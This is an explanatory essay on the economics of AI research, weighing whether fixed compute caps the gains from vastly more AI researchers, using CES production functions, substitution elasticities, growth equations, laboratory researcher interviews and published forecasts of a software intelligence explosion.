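# Compute and Labour in AI Research: Production Functions, Bottlenecks and the Saturation View

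## Compute, researchers and production functions

Research on artificial intelligence has two main inputs, cognitive labour and computing power, or compute. Cognitive labour is the mental work of having ideas, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. People used to do all of it, and AI systems now do part of it. Researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a new method will work, so they need compute to train models and find out.

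Economists and AI forecasters want to know how far researchers can substitute for compute, and compute for researchers. For example, they ask how much faster a laboratory's algorithms would improve if it had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, pose a similar question about a million AI systems, each better than the best human researcher, and report that experts "disagree wildly" on the answer. The question matters chiefly because AI may come to supply the extra researchers, which could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware. Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the production function, which relates the amounts of labour and compute used to the amount of research produced.

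### Three uses of compute

The word "compute" covers three different things in this debate.

Research compute (K) is the computing power used for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that it mainly goes to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas before a company commits to a big run, and models that are never released. Training compute is the computing power used only for the final run, which produces the model a company deploys. Inference compute runs existing models. Companies use it to answer customers' questions and to run AI systems that help with research, and the second use makes it a source of cognitive labour.

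The final training runs of the models OpenAI released accounted for about a tenth of its research and development spending in 2024, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors put its spending that year at $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, plus a $1 billion charge for research whose cost it spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and so put the actual research outlay at $2 billion. It combined this with the training compute, for a total of $5 billion, because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, and it estimated the cost of the final runs separately.

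Denain and Wu made the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because waiting, failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often than in a big run. The OpenAI figures are also old. The company has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and the proportions may have changed too.

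Training compute and research compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but its development as a whole, including experiments, probably took more. So anyone who judged OpenAI's research by the size of its final training runs would have seen a decline.

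The question about a thousandfold workforce holds K fixed and raises only labour. That would be strange with human staff, but it is easy to imagine with AI systems. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that an AI can do everything a human researcher does and that each copy takes c units of compute to run. A laboratory with inference compute K_inf can then run A × K_inf / c copies, where A is the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms therefore let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, while its compute for experiments stays the same.

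Some models leave out research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "compute" to mean only inference compute, and warns that the results leave open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back progress. Readers who apply one paper's finding about "compute" to another have to check which kind it concerns.

### Production functions and substitution

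A production function is a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs produces. In AI research, the inputs are research compute, K, and cognitive labour, L. L includes everything that adds thinking, so faster or cleverer researchers increase it. The output is research effort, F, an index of how much useful research gets done.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other input stays the same. If the number of chips is fixed, the marginal product of researchers falls as their number grows, because more people share the same cluster. How quickly it falls depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes when a firm can readily make up for a lack of one with more of the other. For example, careful thought about which experiment to run might save ten experiments. They are complements when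 the firm can't do this, as when an idea produces nothing useful until someone tests it.

Economists measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If salaries double relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of compute to labour by a factor of 2^σ. With σ at 2, the ratio quadruples. With σ at 0.5, it rises by only about 40%, and with σ at 0 it does not change, because each researcher needs a fixed number of chips regardless of prices. The dividing line between complements and substitutes is σ = 1, where the change in quantities exactly offsets the change in prices and each input keeps the same share of the budget. Below 1, the input that has become more expensive takes a growing share, because the firm cannot replace enough of it to offset the higher price.

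Most models of AI research assume that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. The function with this property is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The compute weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and labour has weight 1 − γ. To keep the formula short, we write it with the substitution parameter ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is equivalent to σ = 1/(1 − ρ). ρ is negative for complements, zero at the dividing line and positive for substitutes. We measure K and L in multiples of what the laboratory has today, so K, L and F all equal 1 today. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the output.

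Two older production functions are special cases. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), in which one per cent more labour raises output by a fixed percentage, however much labour there already is. As ρ falls towards minus infinity (σ = 0), it becomes the Leontief function, F = min(K, L), in which the scarcer input determines output and any surplus of the other adds nothing. With ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and a laboratory could in principle do research with no compute.

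### The ceiling on research effort

For complements, the CES function has a ceiling, and the algebra takes three lines. Keep compute at today's level, K = 1. Then K^ρ is also 1, and the formula becomes

F = [γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Now let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by a growing number, and it shrinks towards zero. The bracket shrinks towards γ, and F rises towards

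γ^(1/ρ)

With γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, for example, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's research effort, however much labour is added. The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling compute doubles it. When ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling, because L^ρ no longer shrinks as labour grows, and more labour keeps adding to the total.

The table gives research effort, as a multiple of today's, when labour grows and compute does not, with γ = 0.5.

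| Production function | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Leontief | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When labour doubles, Cobb-Douglas and the two CES functions give research output of 1.41, 1.40 and 1.38 times the original. A laboratory that doubled its staff would have to measure its output to within a per cent or two to tell which function described it, and nobody can measure research that precisely. At ten times the labour, the results range from 2.4 to 3.2, still too close to distinguish with rough data. At a thousand times, Cobb-Douglas gives more than six times as much research as the CES function with ρ = −0.4.

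The curves start together because, at today's mix of inputs, a 1% increase in labour raises output by (1 − γ)%, or 0.5% in this table, whatever the value of ρ. They diverge as labour grows because this gain falls faster when ρ is more negative. With a thousand times the labour, a further 1% still adds 0.5% to output under Cobb-Douglas, but only 0.2% with ρ = −0.2 and 0.06% with ρ = −0.4.

The height of the ceiling is a poor guide to how soon a laboratory would be limited by it. With ρ = −0.4, a workforce a thousand times larger already reaches 86% of the ceiling. With ρ = −0.2, it reaches only a third of the ceiling of 32, and even a workforce a million times larger reaches only about 24. The saturation view, on which extra labour soon stops helping, therefore requires ρ to be well below zero, not just negative.

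Small changes in ρ also greatly change the ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same formula, also with equal weights, and gets a ceiling of 2 for ρ = −1, 4 for ρ = −0.5, about 100 for ρ = −0.15 and 1,024 for ρ = −0.1. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024 but raises σ only from 0.83 to 0.91, a difference that an economist would normally treat as statistical noise.

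Adding labour increases research output much more if labour and compute are substitutes than if they are complements. With ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2), ten times the labour gives 4.3 times the research, a hundred times gives 30, and a thousand times gives 266.

### What spending shows about the weight of compute

The table uses γ = 0.5 because it is a round number. Economists can estimate the true weight from a firm's accounts, since in a firm that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from one per cent more of that input.

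Suppose a laboratory minimises costs and spends two thirds of its research budget on compute. Buying 1% more compute then costs 0.67% of the budget. The last dollar spent on compute must add as much research as the last dollar spent on salaries, or the laboratory would shift money to the better use. Spending the extra 0.67% on compute therefore adds as much research as using it to buy 0.67% more of every input. Under constant returns, that raises output by 0.67%, matching compute's 67% share of the budget.

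Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prove the rule for any number of inputs and also consider firms that do not minimise costs. Such a firm's spending shares reflect its beliefs about the value of each input, which are still informative, though a laboratory can be wrong about its own research. A laboratory that cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price will value compute above what it pays, so its spending share will understate how much compute matters.

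Ho and Whitfill apply the rule to AI laboratories. They "guess" that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending, and use 67% as their central figure. If K and L are measured as multiples of today's amounts, compute's share of spending equals the weight γ in the CES formula.

The weight γ seems to matter more than Forethought assumes when it treats γ as minor next to ρ. The table uses a γ of a half. If γ is two thirds instead, multiplying the workforce by a thousand gives 10 times today's research effort under Cobb-Douglas, rather than 32 times. The ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4. If anything, the table overstates how much extra labour would add.

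Spending shares give the slope of the production function at today's mix of inputs, but not its curvature. Two laboratories with identical accounts could have different values of σ, such as 0.5 and 2. To estimate σ, a researcher has to observe how the shares move when the price of compute changes relative to salaries. Cunningham and colleagues prefer not to choose a functional form. They think the true one is unclear because it depends on how much extra intelligence is worth in research and on how AI systems differ from people. Instead, they use the slope at the current point and recommend that laboratories measure it repeatedly. Repeated measurements are enough to judge whether progress is speeding up this year, but predicting the effect of a workforce a thousand times larger requires knowing the curvature.

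### From research effort to progress

Research effort must still be turned into better algorithms, which are usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, A. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles. By their figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its original training objective fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

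The equation that links effort to efficiency comes from the growth economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the economy as a whole. In Whitfill and Wu's notation it reads

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Algorithmic efficiency rises at a rate equal to a constant θ, times a power of its current level, times a power of current research effort.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. When many people work at once, some of them try the same thing, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ = 0.5. This affects how to read the table above, because the immediate gain in speed is F^λ and λ is at most 1. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, a thousandfold workforce multiplies research effort by 32, but if λ were 0.5 (a value for illustration only), it would multiply the speed of progress by less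 than six. Forethought reads F directly as the pace of software progress, which amounts to assuming that λ is 1.

The exponent φ determines whether ideas get easier or harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If φ is exactly 1, a constant research effort keeps efficiency growing at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, growth slows as A rises, because the easy gains are gone. Tadepalli's examples of gains that a field can make only once are removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. If φ were above 1, a fixed group of human researchers could make ever faster progress with no help from AI and no new chips, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exponent is well below 1 in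 industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

With φ below 1, a single jump in the workforce does not raise the growth rate permanently. If φ = 0 and λ = 1, again for illustration, and research effort rises tenfold overnight and stays there, the growth rate of A also rises tenfold at first. It then falls as A climbs, and returns to its original level once A is ten times higher. To sustain the faster rate, the laboratory would have to keep increasing its research effort, which it eventually cannot do if K is fixed and ρ is negative.

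Ho and Whitfill doubt that Jones's equation can support the conclusions drawn from it in the AI debate. Jones wrote it for a setting in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas the AI debate applies it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. If research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers, the equation also puts no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in an instant. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A CES function with negative ρ avoids this problem because it puts a ceiling on F, which a Cobb-Douglas function does not. The economist Phil Trammell has instead proposed combining research effort with the current level of software in a CES function with negative ρ, so that a sudden increase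 in effort achieves little until the software improves. Ho and Whitfill think this solves the problem, though the resulting equation is harder to estimate.

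## The case that fixed compute caps research output

The saturation view starts from the fact that researchers have to test their ideas and every test uses compute. Forethought, which disputes the view, sets it out as an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate of a software intelligence explosion. The sceptic grants that many more AI researchers would help a laboratory waste less of its compute, but argues that once it is running the best experiments its chips allow, extra researchers have nothing left to run. The advocate answers that the laboratory would by then be improving its algorithms very fast and could continue at that speed. The sceptic replies that it could not, because ideas get harder to find, so each new gain takes more experiments than the last, and the chips can run only a limited number of experiments a month.

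The argument holds only if ρ is negative and φ is below 1. If φ were 1, a laboratory at the ceiling could keep improving its algorithms indefinitely at several times today's rate.

Erdil (2025), a former researcher at Epoch AI, defends the view in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He thinks software research needs data and compute for experiments as well as cognitive effort. If a laboratory multiplied the effort by many orders of magnitude but left data and compute mostly unchanged, he expects the acceleration would fizzle out. He adds that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale and do nothing for small models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would then struggle both to find such innovations and to use them, since the benefit appears only in training runs larger than its chips can support.

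Erdil calls his own arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade after 2025, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He thinks a runaway acceleration is about as likely as not if his arguments fail. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

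### A figure borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models AI progress as if cognitive labour alone drove it, but warns that experiments probably play a big role too. Epoch AI's later *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* says that a "software-only singularity", Epoch AI's term for a software intelligence explosion, would be about as likely as not if labour were the only input, but that this assumption is most likely wrong.

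Among the software fields that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it cannot show whether more researchers could have replaced them. Epoch AI also points out that scientists have already automated much of their work, first with programming libraries and laboratory equipment and later with AI coding tools, yet the pace of discovery rose only a little. Forethought had quoted Epoch AI's post by April 2025, so this history leaves out the far more capable research agents that laboratories have used since.

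Neither observation gives a value for σ, and Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research. It therefore looks at other industries, where complementary inputs are common. For example, it cites Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, complementarity of that strength would end a software-only singularity after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

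Forethought could not tell how Epoch AI had reached this conclusion, and tried to reconstruct it from the CES function. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of −0.43. With equal weights, this puts the ceiling at about five times today's research effort. Forethought rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets about six. But this ceiling limits the speed of progress, whereas Epoch AI's claim is about the total gain in efficiency before the acceleration ends.

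In Charles Jones's equation, if φ = 0 and λ = 1 as before, the growth rate of efficiency A is proportional to F/A, where F is research effort. F can never exceed five times today's level, so once A has risen fivefold, its growth rate is back at today's rate or lower, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. The acceleration therefore ends before efficiency has risen tenfold, as Epoch AI claims. If φ is 0.5 instead, the difficulty of finding new ideas increases more slowly, and efficiency can rise about 25-fold before growth falls back to today's rate. The claim therefore depends on φ as much as on the elasticity from manufacturing.

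Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, though it has this range only second-hand. The table shows what values within the range would mean for AI research if compute is fixed. One column uses a compute weight of two thirds, which is Ho and Whitfill's central guess at compute's share of research spending.

| ρ | σ | Research effort with labour × 1,000 (γ = 1/2) | Ceiling (γ = 1/2) | Ceiling (γ = 2/3) |
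|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.43 (US manufacturing) | 0.70 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 | 15 |

With equal weights, the ceilings run from 2 to about 100 times today's research effort, and Forethought uses this range when it discusses the objection. Even with a ceiling of 100, a workforce a thousand times larger would achieve only 13 times as much research. With a compute weight of two thirds, the highest ceiling in the table falls to 15. On the borrowed estimates, a thousandfold increase in labour would therefore speed up research by a factor of between about 2 and 13, or by less if compute has the larger weight.

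### What five laboratory researchers expected

Researchers at AI companies can judge from experience how much of their time they spend waiting for experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a thought experiment. In it, each employee of a company gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. The copies run on separate compute. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, so the scenario limits research less than fixed compute would.

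Most of the five expected the time it takes to run experiments to be the main constraint. One said experiments already queued for compute, so more labour would not bring enormous gains. Another listed many things the copies could improve, such as model architectures, training data selection and numerical precision, but said testing each change would still need compute. The interviewers also asked how long a given amount of normal progress would take in the scenario.

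| Researcher | Normal progress → time needed with the AI copies | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years → 2 years; 10 years → 4 to 5 years; 30 years → 10 years | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years → 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years → 0.3 years; 10 years → 3 to 4 years | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years → 1 year; 10 years → 1 to 2 years | 3; 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the guesses as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, and stresses how unsure the researchers were. All five expected far less than a 900-fold gain, but their guesses fit very different production functions. With equal weights and λ = 1, a speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, near the low end of economists' estimates. A speed-up of 20 implies about −0.07, close to Cobb-Douglas. If compute has a weight of two thirds, even Cobb-Douglas gives a speed-up of just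 under 10, so the most optimistic researcher would have to think that labour and compute are substitutes.

Compute growth complicates the comparison, because a company that makes ten years of progress in three gets only three years of compute growth. Guesses for long periods may therefore understate what the copies could do with equal compute. This would fit the answers of researcher 4, who expected a tenfold speed-up over three years of progress but only about threefold over ten.

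The five disagreed most about how much a company could learn from each unit of compute. If the copies ran experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, researcher 1 expected experiments to finish 5% sooner, while researcher 3 expected them to finish ten times sooner. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. The lower estimates partly reflect how good current practice already is. One researcher thought that close to optimal experimental design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

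The researchers also mentioned constraints other than compute. One pointed out that a larger team can slow a project because its members have to divide the work and review each other's code. Another said that fields such as robotics need data from the physical world, which arrives slowly. The guesses therefore reflect a shortage of data and the duplicated effort that λ measures, as well as a shortage of compute.

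The interviews covered only five people, from the interviewers' own professional networks, and took place in March 2024, before AI agents could take over much research work. Forethought thinks the interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress over the next decade. If so, the sample is biased against the saturation view, which makes it more significant that most of them still named compute as the main constraint.

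### Tasks that set the pace

Economists have a more general reason to expect a ceiling. When a result requires many different tasks, the tasks that improve least eventually determine the pace. Amdahl's law in computer science is a version of this. If a program spends two thirds of its running time on a step that nobody can speed up, making everything else instantaneous cuts the running time by only a third, so the program runs 1.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law corresponds to ρ = −1, and the first row of the table above shows the same ceiling of 1.5 for a compute weight of two thirds.

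In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Charles Jones of the growth equation, applies the idea to individual fields of research. In his model, a project consists of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and a CES function with a negative exponent combines their results. The exponent corresponds to ρ, but applies between tasks rather than between labour and compute. A laboratory with a fixed budget spends it on the best available mix of people and machines. If the exponent is −1 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/s², where s is the share of spending on everything else. Wages take about two thirds of US research spending, so infinitely good machines would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25.

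If AI can do only half of what machines do, because the rest requires microscopes, telescopes and buildings, s is five sixths and the factor falls to 1.44. If infinitely capable AI did all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones, the factor would be 4, and with nine tenths of the human ones it would be 225. To reach a factor of 10, even infinitely capable AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks.

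In the case relevant to the saturation view, AI takes over the thinking and experiments become the task that does not improve. If compute accounts for two thirds of a laboratory's spending, Jones's formula again gives a limit of 2.25. This is higher than the 1.5 in the table because Jones lets the laboratory spend its former salary budget on compute. The laboratory can then buy 50% more compute, which raises the limit by 50%. A laboratory that could not obtain more chips would be limited to 1.5.

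Jones bases his exponent on a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. The study compared teams with different members, so it measures how researchers complement one another, not how they complement equipment. For equipment, Jones relies on examples. He would need a lifetime to invert by hand a matrix that his computer inverts in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

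Jones's model does not imply a low ceiling for AI in every field. He names software design and pure mathematics as fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, so a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. He expects much less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments make up a large share of the tasks. AI research produces software, but its methods are largely experimental, and the saturation view depends on it being more like particle physics than software design.

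### Models of the whole economy

Two other papers often come up in the same debate, but they are about the whole economy, not AI laboratories. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, including science, if it has enough compute. Under that assumption, computers take over all the work that is essential for growth, and the growth of compute sets the growth rate of everything else.

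Suppose technology grows at a rate equal to scientific effort divided by Z^β, where Z is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once computers do the science, scientific effort rises in proportion to compute. Growth is then steady only if Z^β rises as fast as compute, which means Z grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β. With β = 1, technology grows as fast as compute, and output grows twice as fast because it benefits from both better technology and more compute. If compute stopped growing, the growth rate of technology would fall towards zero. Restrepo concludes that growth need not become explosive unless compute grows explosively.

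This resembles the saturation view, but for a different reason. Restrepo's model uses compute for cognitive work and has no separate compute for experiments. He also assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work settles at a finite level above zero, so algorithms eventually stop becoming more efficient. Advocates of a software intelligence explosion focus on the period before that, when falling compute requirements let a laboratory run more and more AI researchers on the same chips. Restrepo's result describes the economy after this period and is compatible with a large burst of progress during it.

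Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world through things such as excavators or a surgeon's hands, and an intelligence sector, which directs those actions. Better direction reduces waste until the physical equipment reaches its limits, after which more intelligence adds nothing. In a car factory, smarter controllers can raise output and reduce scrap, but the machines can move only so fast. The model combines the two sectors in a CES function with a negative ρ, so output levels off when intelligence grows and the physical sector does not. In one simulation, wages stop rising some time after AI has taken over all intelligence work, even though the stock of AI doubles every six months.

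They find signs of such saturation in past data. Information technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power was growing exponentially. Across all fields, researchers' productivity has been falling by 8% to 10% a year. They note that patents in computers and electronics are a possible exception, having become more innovative since the 1980s, so intelligence may be more useful for improving intelligence than for changing the physical world.

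Kording and Marinescu's model treats compute as part of AI capital, which grows without limit, rather than as the scarce input. It measures AI capital as hardware multiplied by how fully it is used and by the efficiency of the algorithms. Their argument limits AI research only through the supply of new chips, because building chip factories and data centres is physical work. Epoch AI similarly says that a software-driven acceleration would last only until someone had to do the physical work of obtaining more processors. Kording and Marinescu also take their σ from Oberfield and Raval's work on manufacturing, so their model does not independently support Epoch AI's choice of number.

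### Whether an elasticity from factories applies to AI research

Forethought has several objections to applying estimates from manufacturing to AI research. One is that a factory is not much like a laboratory. Someone who runs a washing machine factory can gain a little by improving every step of production, but has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. The estimates may therefore overstate how much a lack of extra compute would hold back AI researchers.

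Jones's median of −1 is a partial answer, since it comes from research and implies stronger complementarity than the figure for factories. But it describes complementarity between team members, in fields across science and technology. Nobody has shown that the same value holds between researchers and chips.

The size of the extrapolation is a more serious problem. According to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in the data behind typical estimates, but forecasting an intelligence explosion requires knowing what happens when it changes by several orders of magnitude. The CES function assumes that σ stays constant over that whole range, which economists have never tested. Forethought concludes that forecasters should put little weight on the estimates. But the true ceiling could be higher or lower than the calculated one. If laboratories found new ways to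 use abundant labour, σ would rise as labour grew. If they reached the point where every experiment was as informative as it could be, σ would fall towards zero, and research effort would level off sooner than the formula predicts.

Forethought's third objection is that most studies measure how output responds within a year or so, while studies of longer periods tend to find a higher σ. Over the very long run, the Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling, describes economic growth well. To explain this, Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms struggle to use a sudden influx of workers with their existing equipment, but in time invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A laboratory that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might likewise gain little at first and much more after reorganising its research. This could take people decades, but Forethought thinks fast-thinking AI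 systems might do it in days or weeks.

That timetable assumes that reorganisation mostly takes thought. A laboratory also has to test any new way of doing research with less compute, for instance by checking whether results from smaller experiments still hold in larger ones. If those tests need large training runs, the existing chips also limit how quickly the laboratory can reach the long run.

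In response to doubts about the evidence, Epoch AI agrees that it is of low quality and that σ in AI research could be 1 or higher. But inputs elsewhere in the economy are usually complements, so without a good estimate for AI, Epoch AI starts by assuming that the same holds there. A forecaster who leaves compute out of the model or assumes Cobb-Douglas has also chosen a value of σ, with less evidence for it. Whitfill and Wu later tried to estimate σ from AI laboratories' own data, but their two models produced conflicting results.

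Forethought also treats compute and labour as complements in AI research, with a best guess for ρ between −0.2 and 0. It disagrees with Epoch AI mainly about how far below zero ρ lies, but that difference has a large effect. If compute and labour have equal weights, a workforce a thousand times larger would multiply research effort by 4.5 at the manufacturing value of ρ, and by 10 to 32 at Forethought's best guess.

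## The case that researchers can make up for scarce compute

Forethought's case for a ρ close to zero rests mainly on what a laboratory could do with a huge supply of AI researchers and the chips it already has.

### Getting more research from the same chips

Laboratories waste some of their compute when experiments fail overnight with nobody watching, or keep running long after the result is clear. If AI systems supplied abundant labour, they could check every experiment for bugs before launch and stop it once they had learned enough from it. One of the five laboratory researchers whom Forethought interviewed thought that avoiding all bugs would save a lot. This researcher's definition of a bug included running an experiment and realising from the results that it was the wrong one to run. The largest runs would gain less, because teams find most coding errors in smaller trials beforehand.

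AI researchers might also choose better experiments. One interviewee thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few far more valuable than the rest, so a laboratory that picked more of the valuable ones would learn much more from the same compute. Another doubted that selection could improve much, because results are noisy and past experiments are a poor guide to which new ones to try. The interviewees' estimates of the speed-up ranged from 10% to fivefold for better experimental design, and from 5% to a hundredfold for better allocation of staff and chips between projects.

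Engineers could also tune the software at every level. Researcher 2 expected each of four changes to double speed: doing more of the arithmetic at lower precision, adjusting the model's architecture, selecting training data better and improving the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model during training. If the four gains were independent, they would multiply to 16. But the researcher expected overall AI progress to be only about 3.3 times faster.

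Some AI research needs little compute for experiments. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, takes a small share of a laboratory's compute, and one interviewee thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips did. Abundant labour could also improve scaffolding, the prompts and software around a model that let it use tools or divide up a long task. Another suggestion was to organise AI workers into a bureaucracy that produces better work than any one of them could alone, and to train the next model on its output.

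In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) quantify a similar list for their AI 2027 scenario. They consider an AI that matches a company's best coders and a later one that matches its best researchers. In both cases, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human.

| Change | Speed-up from AI coders | Further speed-up from AI researchers |
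|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fixing bugs, stopping early, wasting less | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research judgement from more thinkers | – | 2 to 8 |
| Better research judgement from abler thinkers | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
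| Total | 5 | 417, including the coders' 5 |

To understand the first row, suppose a company gives its most important team 20% of its chips. If it gave that team all of them, the work would go perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. With AI coders, the next experiment would be ready almost at once, and the team could go about five times as fast.

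Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the total of 417 "feels too high" and instead used 25, which they had reached by other methods. They found a similar mismatch in Forethought's interviews. The interviewees' estimates for separate improvements multiply to about 14 on average, but their direct guesses at the overall speed-up average about 5. One likely reason is that the savings overlap. A laboratory that uses better judgement to avoid a useless experiment can't also save compute by ending that experiment early. The lists are better evidence that many improvements exist than of their combined size.

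### More, faster and smarter researchers

Economists estimate σ by comparing firms or periods with different numbers of workers per machine. Forethought points out that these estimates cover only an increase in the number of workers, whereas AI could also make researchers faster and smarter. It expects scarce compute to be less limiting when researchers improve in all three ways than when only their number grows, so it raises its estimate of ρ.

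Extra researchers work in parallel, so they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Faster researchers avoid much of this, since one mind can finish a long chain of reasoning sooner. But to a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast, an experiment seems to take 30 times as long. If everyone speeds up this much, they have a thirtieth as much compute for each year of thinking, though they fit 30 years of thinking into each calendar year.

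Kokotajlo and Lifland use this equivalence to estimate the gain. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they could work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so staff who worked 30 times as fast would make progress about seven times as fast.

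The same six people expected ten times the compute to speed them up by only 18%. Their two median answers fit a CES function with a ρ of about −0.6 and a compute weight of about 0.12. That is stronger complementarity than in manufacturing. The ceiling with fixed compute is still about a 36-fold speed-up, because compute has so little weight in their work. Laboratories that spend most of their research budget on compute would have a much lower ceiling for the same ρ.

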